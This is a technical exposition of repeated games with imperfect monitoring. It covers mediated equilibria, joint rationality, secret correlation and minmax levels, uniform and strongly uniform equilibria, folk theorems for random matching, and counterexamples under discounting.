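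The earlier game with quiet and loud players shows how to calculate l(q). Let player 1 have weight q and player 2 weight 1 − q, and suppose the suspects' similar decisions cause an alarm with probability m. Their weighted payoff is (1 − q)m under response W and q(1 − m) under response E. The smaller of the two is largest when m = q, so l(q) = q(1 − q). The requirement

$$q\,x^1+(1-q)\,x^2\ \ge\ q(1-q)\quad\text{for all } q\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

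is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{x^1}+\sqrt{x^2}\ge 1.$$

The mediator can hold both suspects to 1/4, or one to 1/9 and the other to 4/9, but cannot hold both to 1/5. The boundary of the pairs it can impose is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes the set of payoffs, whereas in two-player games a finite list is always enough.

### A cheater whose identity is hidden

To prove the theorem, Renault and Tomala replace the players with a single opponent of the mediator, called the cheater. Chance first picks one of the original players. The cheater learns which one, but the mediator does not. At each stage, the cheater chooses a decision for that player and receives that player's payoff, while the mediator chooses the recommendations and sees the reports.

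Being faithful is an equilibrium of the original game with the mediator exactly when it is optimal for the cheater, whichever player chance has picked. One cheater can represent all the players because an equilibrium only has to deter deviations by one player at a time.

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced games of this kind, in which one side knows a hidden state. Renault and Tomala use a theorem that Elon Kohlberg derived from Blackwell's approachability in 1975. Here it implies that the mediator can hold the cheater to xⁱ for every possible identity i at once if and only if x is jointly rational. Similar decisions matter because they give the mediator no information about the cheater's identity.

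The mediator also needs a way to notice cheating. Let p be a robust distribution with the desired payoff, and suppose signals contain no noise. The mediator draws its recommendations from p but, as in the earlier one-sided example, mixes in surprises with probability 1/√t at stage t. These surprises are drawn uniformly from all action profiles, so they expose any detectable decision. A single impossible report starts a permanent punishment.

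When signals are random, the mediator divides the game into blocks, with m¹⁰ stages in block m. At each stage of block m, it makes a uniformly random recommendation with probability 1/m. For every recommended profile, it tests whether the frequency of each combination of reports is within 1/m of its expected value. If any test fails, the mediator punishes from block m + 1 to the end of block m² and then returns to the main plan.

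This punishment is long enough to wipe out earlier gains, because the first m blocks last about m¹¹/11 stages and the first m² blocks last about m²²/11. False alarms are rare, because each of the |A| action profiles comes up about m⁹/|A| times or more in block m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of a false alarm in that block is at most proportional to 1/m⁷. These bounds have a finite sum, so if everyone is faithful, the punishments almost surely stop.

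### Why the formula limits other equilibria too

Players can always ignore a mediator, so every uniform equilibrium payoff belongs to C. Renault and Tomala show in their survey that the same holds for equilibrium payoffs of discounted games and of games with a fixed number of stages.

In the discounted case, take an ε-equilibrium in which everyone is faithful. Let μ be the discounted frequencies with which the mediator recommends each action profile, so that the payoff is g(μ). Suppose player i uses an undetectable decision δⁱ at every stage. The mediator still receives reports with the same probabilities, so μ does not change. Player i earns $g^i_{\delta^i}(\mu)$, which exceeds $g^i(\mu)$ by at most ε. Any limit of these frequencies as ε goes to zero is therefore robust.

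For joint rationality, fix the weights q and take similar decisions that attain the maximum in l(q). Let ν be the frequencies of the recommendations if one of the suspects uses her decision at every stage. These frequencies are the same whichever suspect deviates. Since none of them can gain more than ε,

$$l(q)\ \le\ \sum_i q^i g^i_{\delta^i}(\nu)\ \le\ \sum_i q^i g^i(\mu)+\varepsilon.$$

The payoff is therefore jointly rational up to an error of ε. The same argument covers finitely repeated games if we replace discounted averages with ordinary ones. We can rule out a payoff for all these games by showing that it violates one condition on the stage game.

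### Which signals make every individually rational payoff possible?

Some signals are good enough that the mediator can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff, whatever the payoff function. (Individual rationality here allows the punishers to correlate their actions.) For deterministic signals, Renault and Tomala give two conditions:

- **No undetectable deviation.** No action has a different action as a safe replacement.
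- **No similar deviations.** For any two players, the mediator can recommend a pair of actions such that, for some actions of the others, a third player's signal shows which of the two deviated.

With two players, every such payoff is possible for all payoff functions if and only if there is no undetectable deviation. With three or more, this condition is still necessary, and the two conditions together are sufficient. Renault and Tomala left open what the exact condition is.

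To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a player has an action *b* that is a safe replacement for action *a*. We can then choose payoffs that make the game a prisoner's dilemma in which *a* is cooperation and *b* is defection. The player would always switch to *b*, so no equilibrium can rely on *a*.

The two-player argument also applies to the running example, where the signals are random. Every defection changes the other player's signal probabilities, so the mediator can sustain the whole quadrilateral of feasible and individually rational payoffs. Lehrer's construction lets the two players sustain the same payoffs without a mediator.

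### Players who observe only their neighbours

There are no similar deviations if at least two other players see each player's actions, because a false accusation then meets a contradicting witness. Renault and Tomala illustrate what happens with fewer witnesses by placing the players in separate rooms, where each sees only what happens in her own room:

- A player who is alone can deviate unseen, so her recommended action must always be a best reply given what the recommendation tells her about the others.
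- Two players who share a room can accuse each other, so their payoffs must satisfy the joint rationality conditions for the pair.
- In a room with three or more players, the witnesses can identify a deviator, and only individual rationality matters.

In another example, three players are arranged in a circle, where player 2 sees player 1's action, player 3 sees player 2's, and player 1 sees player 3's. Every deviation is detectable. But if player 2 reports that player 1 played the wrong action, the mediator cannot tell whether player 1 deviated or player 2 lied, because nobody else saw the action. With the payoffs of the earlier game in which players 1 and 2 accuse each other of grabbing, x¹ + x² ≥ 2 must again hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, the ambiguity would not matter, since all three players could defect.

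Renault and Tomala (1998) studied the case where players have no mediator and can send messages only through the network. The network's shape matters more here. A general folk theorem requires any two players to be connected by two directed paths that share no intermediate player, so that no single player can block a message.

The network may also determine who affects whose payoff. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies discounting players whose payoffs depend only on their own and their neighbours' actions. Players see their own payoffs but not each other's actions, and can send private and public messages. Any deviation changes every neighbour's payoff, but a neighbour may not know who caused the change.

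Laclau proves that a folk theorem holds for all such payoff functions if and only if, for any two players, some third player is a neighbour of exactly one of them. If player i suspects j and k, a third player who is a neighbour of j but not of k can say whether her own payoff changed too. She might lie, so the strategies also require players to confess their past deviations. A circle of five players satisfies the condition, but a circle of four doesn't, because players opposite each other have the same two neighbours. A network in which everyone is connected to everyone else also fails the condition.

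### How far can players push someone down without a mediator?

Without a mediator, even the punishment level is hard to calculate. A player's independent minmax level vⁱ assumes that the others randomise independently. Her correlated minmax level allows them to use a joint lottery:

$$w^i=\min_{x^{-i}\in\Delta(A^{-i})}\ \max_{x^i}\ g^i(x^i,x^{-i}),$$

where Δ(A⁻ⁱ) contains all probability distributions over the others' combinations of actions. In a repeated game, the others may be able to create such a lottery from information that she lacks. The repeated-game minmax level $v^i_\infty$ is the lowest number z such that, for every ε > 0, the others have strategies that keep her expected average payoff at or below z + ε in every sufficiently long game, whatever she does. It satisfies

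$$w^i\le v^i_\infty\le v^i.$$

The upper bound holds because the other players can use their independent punishment at every stage, and the lower bound holds because the punished player can always choose a best reply to the joint distribution she expects.

Renault and Tomala give a three-player example. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, present the same payoffs as a story. Two lovers, players 1 and 2, each go to place A or place B, while a duenna, player 3, guards one of the places. Player 3 gets −1 if the lovers meet at the unguarded place and 0 otherwise.

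If each lover chooses at random independently, they meet at the unguarded place with probability 1/4 wherever player 3 goes. No other pair of independent lotteries does better, so v³ = −1/4. If they could secretly toss one coin and both follow it, they would succeed half the time, so w³ = −1/2.

In Renault and Tomala's version, players 1 and 2, the lovers, see all actions, but player 3 sees only player 2's. At odd stages, the lovers choose independently and at random. At even stages, both go where player 1 went at the previous stage. Player 3 did not see that choice, so to her the two possible meeting places are equally likely. She gets −1/4 on average at odd stages and −1/2 at even stages, so her overall average is −3/8.

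The lovers can do better by using old secrets and creating new ones at the same stage. Suppose they use a shared secret to pick A or B with equal probability. Each lover independently goes to the chosen place with probability 1 − x and to the other place with probability x. They meet at each place with probability ((1 − x)² + x²)/2.

To see how long they can keep this up, measure their secrets by entropy, roughly the number of fair coin tosses that a random record is worth. A choice with probabilities x and 1 − x has an entropy of

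$$h(x)=-x\log_2x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

bits. The lovers' two independent choices create 2h(x) bits of new information at each stage, which both of them observe. Player 3 learns one bit, because player 2's action looks like a fair coin toss to her. The lovers' stock of secrets therefore changes by 2h(x) − 1 bits per stage:

| Probability x of ignoring the secret | Change in the stock of secrets per stage | Player 3's expected payoff |
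|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 bit | −0.25 |
| 0.11 | 0 | −0.402 |
| 0 | −1 bit | −0.5 |

The earlier strategy alternates between the top and bottom rows. If the lovers instead choose x so that h(x) = 1/2, which gives x ≈ 0.110, they use up secrets exactly as fast as they create them. Over long sub-blocks, they can use the secrets from one sub-block to coordinate in the next. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that this is the best they can do, so

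$$v^3_\infty=-\frac{x^2+(1-x)^2}{2}\approx-0.402.$$

(The preprint of Renault and Tomala's survey omits the minus sign.) A payoff of −0.3 for player 3 is therefore individually rational in the repeated game, although it is below her independent minmax level.

Gossner and Tomala solve a class of games in this way, by optimising over the distributions that the players' supply of secrets allows. They assume that the punishers all have the same information, that they see everything the punished player sees, and that her own action does not affect her signal. Gossner, Laraki and Tomala (2009), in *Informationally optimal correlation*, fully solve the optimisation problem for two punishers with two actions each, as with the lovers.

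*Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring: The Need for Nonstationary Strategies* (2007) shows that the optimum sometimes requires players to combine one way of playing that builds up secrets with another that uses them. All the early examples needed only one way of playing, such as the lovers' constant x.

### When private signals do not help the punishers

Gossner and Hörner ask which signals leave a player's punishment level at vⁱ, whatever the payoffs. Good monitoring alone does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, the duenna sees both lovers' actions perfectly, but the lovers receive the same random signal, which contains no information about her action. They can use it as a secret coin toss at every stage to hold her to −1/2.

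Public signals can also help the punishers. Suppose all three players learn only whether the lovers went to the same place, and player 3 does not observe her payoff. Each lover can work out where the other went from this signal and his own action, but player 3 cannot. If both lovers then go forever to the place player 1 went first, every later signal is the same and player 3 never learns where they are.

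The punishers gain nothing if, given what the punished player knows, their own information is independent. Gossner and Hörner show that a weaker condition is enough, because she can deliberately blur her signal. In their example, player 3 sees one of two equally likely signals, here called red and blue, while players 1 and 2 each see a high or a low signal:

| Player 3 sees | Both high | Only player 1 high | Only player 2 high | Both low |
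|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2/9 | 0 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| Blue | 2/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 2/9 |

The signals of players 1 and 2 are correlated given either colour. Suppose player 3 keeps the colour she saw with probability 1/5, switches it with probability 4/5, and remembers only the result. If she remembers red, the signal pairs (high, high), (high, low), (low, high) and (low, low) have probabilities 2/9, 4/9, 1/9 and 2/9. The two signals are then independent, with player 1's high with probability 2/3 and player 2's with probability 1/3. If she remembers blue, they are also independent, with these two probabilities swapped. By choosing a best reply to the colour she remembers, player 3 gets at least her independent minmax payoff.

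Gossner and Hörner prove that, in a one-shot game where players see such signals before acting, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the punishment level to equal vⁱ for every payoff function. If no blurring makes the others' signals independent, some payoff function lets them push the player below vⁱ. In a repeated game, a player's signal includes her own action, and suitable blurring must exist for every profile of independent mixed actions. The condition is then sufficient for the punishment level to equal vⁱ, but not necessary.

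Even a little correlation can matter in a long game. Suppose that at each stage the lovers both see a rare signal with some small probability, while player 3 observes nothing. After many stages, whether the signal has appeared more often than expected is almost a fair coin toss, which the lovers can use to choose a meeting place for the rest of the game. Gossner and Hörner show that this cannot happen if player 3's signals are informative enough about the others' actions. If, in addition, the others' signals are close enough to independent given hers, her punishment level is close to vⁱ for every discount factor.

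### Cases without a formula

Renault and Tomala listed the main gaps in 2011, and solutions have been hard to find since. They asked about punishment levels outside Gossner and Tomala's class, and about which signals let the uniform equilibrium payoffs fill the whole set C without a mediator. Laclau's later theorem does not answer the second question, because it gives the players free communication.

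Another gap is the two-player game in which player 1 observes nothing. Player 1 can never react to what player 2 does, so player 2 must come close to maximising his own long-run payoff against whatever plan player 1 follows. If that plan is random, player 2 may have to give up payoff at some stages to learn about it. A general formula would have to describe what he chooses to learn and how he uses that information to punish player 1. Player 2's own punishment level causes no difficulty, because the independent and correlated levels are always equal with two players.

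## What do these equilibria guarantee about long-run payoffs?

By definition, every uniform equilibrium guarantees that the players' expected average payoffs converge and that, in every sufficiently long game, a player who deviates alone gains at most ε on average. It follows that the same strategies are an approximate equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players who discount future payoffs. These guarantees hold even where no formula for the equilibrium payoffs is known.

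### From long averages to patient players

Let x₁, x₂, … be a player's expected payoffs at successive stages, and let $\bar x_T$ be the average of the first T. Since $\delta^{t-1}=(1-\delta)\sum_{T\ge t}\delta^{T-1}$, we can change the order of summation in her discounted payoff:

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t\ge1}\delta^{t-1}x_t=(1-\delta)^2\sum_{T\ge1}\delta^{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t=\sum_{T\ge1}T(1-\delta)^2\delta^{T-1}\,\bar x_T.$$

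This is the weighted average of finite averages mentioned earlier. The weights add up to 1, because the formula also holds if every payoff is 1. The total weight w on horizons shorter than T₀ satisfies

$$w\le(1-\delta)^2\sum_{T<T_0}T\le\frac{\big(T_0(1-\delta)\big)^2}{2},$$

which goes to zero as δ approaches 1.

Now let σ be a uniform equilibrium with payoff x. Choose T₀ so that over every horizon from T₀ on, player i gets at least xⁱ − ε if she follows σ and at most xⁱ + ε if she deviates. Let D be the difference between her highest and lowest stage payoffs. Over short horizons, deviating raises her average by at most D, and over the others by at most 2ε. Her gain in discounted payoff is therefore at most

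$$2\varepsilon+wD.$$

This bound does not depend on the deviation, because T₀ does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, D = 4. If T₀ is one million and δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, the short horizons have a weight of at most 0.005 and add at most 0.02 to the possible gain. If δ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, their weight is about 0.26 and they can add about 1, which is too much for the bound to be useful. The bound therefore helps only when the player is patient relative to T₀, which can be very large.

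Deb and colleagues point out that these equilibrium strategies work even if the players have different discount factors and don't know each other's, whereas equilibria of discounted games with imperfect monitoring usually have to be tailored to one common discount factor.

The converse is false, as Renault and Tomala note. For example, suppose player 1 has a button, and player 2 decides at each stage whether she gets −1, 0 or 1. Player 2 always gets 0, and both see everything. He gives her 0 until she presses the button. If she first presses it at stage N, he gives her −1 for the next 2N stages, 1 for the following 3N, −1 for another N, and 0 forever after. After 6N stages her total payoff is N, an average of 1/6 per stage. She can choose N as large as she likes, so the plan in which she never presses the button is not a uniform equilibrium.

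Yet no player who discounts would press it, however patient she is. By the formula above, her discounted gain is a weighted sum of her running totals. The totals up to stage 5N add up to −4N², while the later ones add up to only N² and have smaller weights, so her gain is negative. Because discounting takes the totals at all stages into account, she cannot profit from being ahead for only a short time.

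It is also unclear whether every payoff of an exact equilibrium with discounting is a uniform equilibrium payoff. Renault and Tomala thought this likely in 2011 but had no proof.

### What the definition does not promise

A player in a uniform equilibrium may be able to gain a lot in total by deviating. In the earlier schedule for the noisy prisoner's dilemma, block k has k sub-blocks of k³ stages each. A player who defects throughout the last sub-block of each of the first 100 blocks gains about 25.5 million units, and her total gain keeps growing if she continues. But those blocks last 2.05 billion stages, so she gains only about 0.012 per stage.

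Early payoffs in a uniform equilibrium can be poor. If the players defect for the first million stages and then begin the schedule, their strategies still form a uniform equilibrium with payoff (3, 3). But a player with discount factor δ = 0.9999 gets a discounted payoff of almost exactly 1, because the stages after the first million have a total weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

The definition also doesn't set how quickly the possible gain from deviating must shrink. With perfect monitoring, a player who deviates from constant cooperation raises her average payoff over T stages by at most 1/T. In the noisy schedule, the bound on her gain is proportional to 1/k after k blocks, which take about k⁵/5 stages. Dividing the bound by ten therefore requires a game about 100,000 times as long.

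### Why the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma is consistent with this

The only exact equilibrium payoff of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma is (1, 1), at every length and with any signals. Renault and Tomala prove a general version of this, which allows the players a mediator, by induction on the number of stages. If the result holds for T stages, then in any equilibrium of the game with T + 1 stages, each player expects an average of exactly 1 from stage 2 on, because the players are then in an equilibrium of the T-stage game. A player who deviates at stage 1 can still secure 1 at every later stage by defecting. Deviating therefore can't lower her later payoff, so both players defect at stage 1 too.

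This argument fails at its first step if we allow a small tolerance. Suppose two players with perfect monitoring cooperate for 1,000 stages, and each switches to permanent defection if the other defects. The best deviation is to defect at the last stage, which gains one unit in total, or 0.001 per stage on average. The strategies therefore form a 0.001-Nash equilibrium with payoff (3, 3). The induction starts by eliminating this gain at the last stage, then repeats the step for each of the other 999 stages.

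So the result depends on the order of the limits. If we fix the length of the game and let ε go to zero, the set of ε-equilibrium payoffs shrinks to (1, 1). Uniform equilibrium instead fixes ε and lets the game get longer, and the set then includes payoffs close to (3, 3) once the game is long enough.

The gap is wide here because the only equilibrium of the stage game holds both players to their minmax levels. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna proved in 1987 that, under perfect monitoring, if for each player some stage-game equilibrium gives her more than her minmax level, the exact equilibrium payoffs of the finite games converge to the whole set of feasible and individually rational payoffs. The players can end the game with these better equilibria, from which no one gains by deviating, and deter earlier deviations by threatening to withhold them.

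### Lower, upper and Banach-limit equilibria

The choice between uniform, lower, upper and Banach equilibrium matters when a deviator's average payoff keeps rising and falling.

This happens in the earlier game in which players 1 and 2 accuse each other of grabbing, if player 3 punishes them in alternating, ever longer phases. Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0). At each stage of the odd phases, player 3 gives player 2 a payoff of 2 and player 1 a payoff of 0, and in the even phases the payoffs are swapped. The first phase lasts one stage, and each later phase k lasts k times as long as all earlier phases combined.

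| End of phase | Stages of punishment so far | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 360 | 0.28 | 1.72 |
| 8 | 181,440 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1,814,400 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

The low points of both averages go to zero, which satisfies the lower criterion. But the two averages always add up to 2, so at every date at least one suspect has an average of 1 or more, which is twice the target. The lower criterion doesn't reflect this because it uses player 1's average at the ends of odd phases and player 2's at the ends of even phases.

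The other criteria all reject this punishment. Uniform equilibrium requires deterring both suspects at the same date. The upper limit of each suspect's average is 2. Banach limits preserve sums, so the suspects' two payoffs add up to 2, though different Banach limits may divide that total differently. Under discounting, suppose player 1 deviates, phase 100 starts after S stages, and her discount factor δ satisfies 1/(1 − δ) = 10S. Almost all the weight then falls on phase 100, in which player 3 pays her, and her discounted payoff is about 1.81. For any discount factor, there is a higher one at which the deviation is profitable.

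In the cases theorists have solved, only lower equilibrium can have different payoffs from the others. Lehrer's *Correlated equilibria in two-player repeated games with nonobservable actions* (1992) compares all four criteria and shows that upper, uniform and Banach equilibria have the same payoffs, while the lower criterion generally allows more. Renault and Tomala report that uniform and Banach payoffs are also the same in games with semi-standard signals and in every game with a mediator.

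### Guarantees after every history

A uniform equilibrium controls expected payoffs, which may be quite different from the payoffs players actually receive. Suppose two players with perfect monitoring each choose between cooperating and defecting with equal probability at the first stage. If their actions match, they follow a path with long-run average payoffs of (3.5, 1.5), and otherwise one with averages of (1.5, 3.5). Permanent punishment deters later deviations. Neither player can change the odds of a match at the first stage, so this is a uniform equilibrium with expected payoff (2.5, 2.5), although each player's actual long-run average is either 1.5 or 3.5.

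Permanent punishment has a related weakness. If one player defects by mistake, both earn 1 from then on, although the equilibrium payoff was 3.

The strongly uniform equilibrium of Deb and colleagues excludes both cases. A strategy profile σ is a strongly uniform equilibrium with payoff x if its expected average payoffs converge to x and, after every history h and for every player i:

1. If everyone follows σ from then on, player i's actual average payoff over the stages after h converges to xⁱ with probability one.
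2. If player i deviates after h, the upper limit of her actual average payoff is at most xⁱ with probability one.
3. For every ε > 0 there is a T₀ such that, for every T ≥ T₀, no deviation after h raises her expected average over the next T stages by more than ε.

Here a history is a complete record of the game so far, including everything that player i did not see. The third condition therefore holds whatever she believes about the past. It is close to Fudenberg and Levine's sequential notion, and it does not follow from the second condition, because T₀ must be the same for all deviations. Under the first condition, the players forgive any mistake in the long run, since their average payoffs return to x.

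These extra requirements do not exclude any payoffs. Deb and colleagues prove that in every repeated game with finitely many players, actions and signals, uniform and strongly uniform equilibria have the same set of payoffs. Every uniform equilibrium payoff from Lehrer's constructions can therefore also be reached in a strongly uniform equilibrium, although the players may need different strategies.

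The proof again joins finite games together. Let x be a uniform equilibrium payoff. For each length L, let ε_L be the smallest number for which some profile σ_L of the L-stage game gives every player a payoff within ε_L of xⁱ and holds every deviator to at most xⁱ + ε_L. Playing a good profile for L stages and then another for L′ stages shows that

$$(L+L')\,\varepsilon_{L+L'}\le L\,\varepsilon_L+L'\,\varepsilon_{L'}.$$

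Because x is a uniform equilibrium payoff, ε_L comes arbitrarily close to zero. Together with this inequality, that implies that ε_L converges to zero.

In block L, the players use σ_L in L² sub-blocks of L stages each, starting afresh every time. If everyone follows the plan, the average payoffs of these sub-blocks are independent draws with a mean within ε_L of xⁱ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average over the whole block differs from that mean by ε or more with probability at most

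$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2L^2},$$

where R bounds the size of all payoffs. Over all blocks, these probabilities have a finite sum. The Borel–Cantelli lemma states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The block averages therefore converge to xⁱ with probability one. An unfinished block does not matter in the limit, because block L makes up only about 4/L of all play up to its end.

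If player i deviates, we can treat each sub-block as a single stage of a larger game. The others make new, independent draws in every sub-block, so the strategic Tchebychev inequality gives the same bound on the probability that her average payoff over the block exceeds xⁱ + ε_L + ε. After any history, the players start a new sub-block within L stages, and the argument applies from there.

### Why false punishments stop

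Deb and colleagues conclude that punishments almost surely cease, which is stronger than what the definition requires. The definition only concerns average payoffs, so it excludes punishments that lower payoffs for a lasting share of the time, but brief ones could still recur forever at ever longer intervals.

As before, false alarms eventually stop if their probabilities have a finite sum. In the schedule for the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the bounds on these probabilities add up to about 0.36, so if nobody deviates, the expected number of blocks with a false alarm in the whole infinite game is less than one. The probability of any false alarm from block 10 on is below one in ten million. The players never learn that they have seen the last false alarm, and they keep testing each other.

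### Strangers who meet at random

Deb and colleagues designed the concept for random matching games, in which members of two communities of M players each meet anonymously in pairs to play the stage game. Players see their partner's action in each period but learn nothing about other matches.

A victim of cheating can't find the cheater again, but in the 1990s Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that players can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if anyone who meets a defector then defects against everyone. Each defection alerts another player, until the whole population defects. Their arguments rely on defection always giving the punisher a short-term gain in the prisoner's dilemma. In other games, a punisher may lose both immediately and later.

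Deb and colleagues prove that players in two communities can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff of any stage game in a strongly uniform equilibrium. Play is divided into blocks, and block l has l⁴ periods. The players start each block on an agreed path of actions that leads to the target payoff. A player who sees a deviation becomes "infected" and plays the action that minmaxes the other community until the block ends, when everyone returns to the path.

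How fast does the infection spread? Let α be the highest probability that the punishment assigns to any single action. As long as some innocent player is not yet infected, an infected player has a chance of at least

$$p=\frac{1-\alpha}{M}$$

of infecting somebody new in each period. The 1/M is a lower bound on the chance of meeting a player who is not yet infected, and 1 − α is a lower bound on the chance that the infected player's action looks wrong to that partner. In l² periods, the expected number of new infections would be at least pl² if the supply of uninfected players never ran out. Only 2M − 2 are necessary, so for long blocks this is far more than enough. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that somebody is still uninfected is at most 1/l^(6/5).

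If the punishment is a pure action, α = 1 and the bound fails, so the punishment could look the same as the agreed path for long stretches. Infected players who punish with a pure action therefore first choose uniformly at random among all their actions for l² periods.

The proof divides a block into three parts according to when the first deviation happens:

- **In the last l³ periods.** The punishment may come too late, but these periods are only 1/l of the block, so the deviator gains little.
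- **In the middle.** Up to this point the path has paid about its long-run average. Everyone is infected after about l² more periods, and at least l³ − l² periods of punishment remain. By the strategic inequality, this is long enough to hold the deviator's actual average during the punishment close to her minmax level or below it.
- **In the first l³ periods.** The path may not yet be close to its long-run average, but the punishment covers almost the whole block.

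For a fixed ε, the probability that a deviator gains more than a small multiple of ε in block l is at most

$$\frac1{l^{6/5}}+\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2(l^3-l^2)}.$$

These bounds have a finite sum because 6/5 is greater than 1, so with probability one she makes such gains in only finitely many blocks.

Suppose 10 players in each community play the running prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring within each match, and they are supposed to cooperate in block 20, which has 160,000 periods. A cooperating partner always notices a defection, so an infected player has at least a 10% chance of infecting somebody new in each period. After 400 periods, the probability that any of the other 18 players is still uninfected is at most about one in 10,000. Ignoring this small chance, a player who defects from the first period averages at most about 1.01 in the block, and one who starts halfway through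 averages at most about 2.01. The best time to start defecting is near the end, and even then she gains at most 400 units, or 0.0025 per period averaged over the block.

### More than two communities

With three or more communities, one player from each meets in every match, and the players have to learn which community the deviator belongs to. Deb and colleagues add communication blocks after the blocks in which players earn the payoffs. In the communication blocks, the players go through the communities one at a time, and each player takes one action to accuse the community or another to not accuse it. A player believes an accusation only if members of at least two communities make it, so nobody believes a single liar, who belongs to only one.

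An honest accusation spreads in two rounds. Suppose there are three communities and a member of community 1 deviates. Her two partners, from communities 2 and 3, see the deviation. In the first round, only members of community 1 can hear the accusation from two different communities, because a member of community 2 never meets anyone else from his own community. In the second round, members of community 1 accuse their own community as well, and everyone else can then hear two accusations. Since the players are anonymous, they punish the deviator's whole community.

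The players can sustain every feasible payoff that gives each community at least its repeated-game minmax level, which may be lower than the independent minmax level. In one example, players from three communities with two members each choose among five actions, and player 3 gets −1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Independent lotteries can hold her to −1/25. But suppose that in every second period, members of community 1 repeat their last action and members of community 2 copy the action they last saw from community 1. In those periods, player 3 has a 1/4 chance of meeting the two players who last met each other without her. They then choose the same action, and she can only guess it, so she expects −1/5. This holds her overall average to at most −0.045, compared with −0.04 under independent lotteries. Deb and colleagues give no general formula for the repeated-game minmax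 level.

When there is noise within matches, the folk theorem requires a further condition. With two communities, it still holds if each community can distinguish every pure action of the other from all other actions, including mixed ones. The earlier example fails this condition because a player can imitate half-hearted cooperation by tossing a coin.

If members of the same community may earn different amounts, some can earn more than any individually rational payoff profile of the stage game would give them. For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the partner gets −1. If two of the 10 members of community 2 free ride, as in the earlier example, they average 2, the other eight average 1, and the members of community 1 average 0.6. No single pair of players could sustain a payoff of 2, since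 the partner would get −1. Deb and colleagues doubt that a full folk theorem holds for such unequal payoffs, because players with low payoffs could impersonate those with high ones.

### Reading ε as a moral cost

Deb and colleagues interpret the tolerance of ε as reflecting a moral cost of breaking the social norm, rather than irrationality. They state that if players suffer any cost λ > 0 each time they break the norm, a strongly uniform equilibrium is an exact sequential equilibrium of the discounted game with this cost, provided the players are patient enough.

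For this to work, the moral cost has to be subtracted from a player's average payoff. At the last stage of a block, a defection in the prisoner's dilemma gains one unit and nobody punishes it, so a cost of 0.01 units would not prevent it. A cost of 0.01 in average discounted payoff would, but with δ = 1 − 10⁻⁶ that equals losing 10,000 units at once, which is far more than the one unit gained by defecting. The patience that players need may also depend on the history, because later blocks are longer, and with a fixed discount factor the blocks eventually become longer than any player's horizon.

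In random matching, players who discount do not need these growing blocks. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved a folk theorem for the discounted game, in which players have no records of past play and can communicate only through their actions. Their only restriction on the stage game is full dimensionality, meaning that its feasible payoffs do not all lie in a lower-dimensional set, such as a line in a two-player game.

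## Do blocks and tests still work when players discount and optimise exactly?

If players discount future payoffs and optimise exactly, a full restart, in which they forget everything at the start of each block, rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Nothing they do in one block affects the next, so each block is a finite game with a known last stage, and both players defect throughout. In an ε-equilibrium, players can forgo the one-unit gain from defecting at the last stage of a long block, but players who optimise exactly will take it.

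These players therefore have to carry something over from one block to the next. They also have to design the test differently, because a player who knows her record so far will adjust her behaviour to it.

### A payoff that only approximate equilibria reach

Even with perfect monitoring, exact optimisation can put some payoffs out of reach. Forges, Mertens and Neyman (1986) showed this in *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting*. Renault and Tomala give the payoffs, in which player 3 has no decision to make:

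| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays top** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays bottom** | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The payoffs of players 1 and 2 always add up to 1, and each can secure 1/2 by playing each action with probability 1/2. The payoff (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is feasible and individually rational. The players reach it if player 2 always plays right while player 1 alternates between top and bottom.

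This plan is a uniform equilibrium. If Player 1 plays bottom when she should play top, she earns 1 instead of 0, but Player 2 then holds her to 1/2 forever. Her long-run average under the plan is also 1/2, so her total gain from deviating is bounded.

With discounting, the same small gain gives player 1 a reason to deviate from the plan. When the plan calls for top, following it is worth δ/(1 + δ) to player 1, and deviating is worth 1 − δ + δ/2. For δ = 0.99, these are about 0.497 and 0.505. The difference shrinks as δ approaches 1 but is positive for every δ < 1.

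No other plan does better. In an exact equilibrium, players 1 and 2 must each expect 1/2 after every history that can occur. If player 2 favoured one column at some stage, player 1 could exploit this and still secure 1/2 from the next stage on. Both must therefore randomise equally at every stage, which gives player 3 a payoff of 1/4. The only discounted equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 1/2, 1/4), however patient the players are.

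The example is a special case because players 1 and 2 can never both get more than their minmax levels. Renault and Tomala note that under perfect monitoring the discounted folk theorem holds for two players, and for more players if some feasible payoff gives everyone more than their minmax level.

### A larger loss with a shared public signal

Imperfect monitoring can greatly increase the efficiency lost when players optimise exactly. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a partnership in which every discounted equilibrium falls short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the partners are. Without discounting, the partners can reach every efficient payoff that both prefer to the one-period equilibrium.

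*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with the payoffs of the running example, lowered by one unit, but the players see a single public signal. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect.

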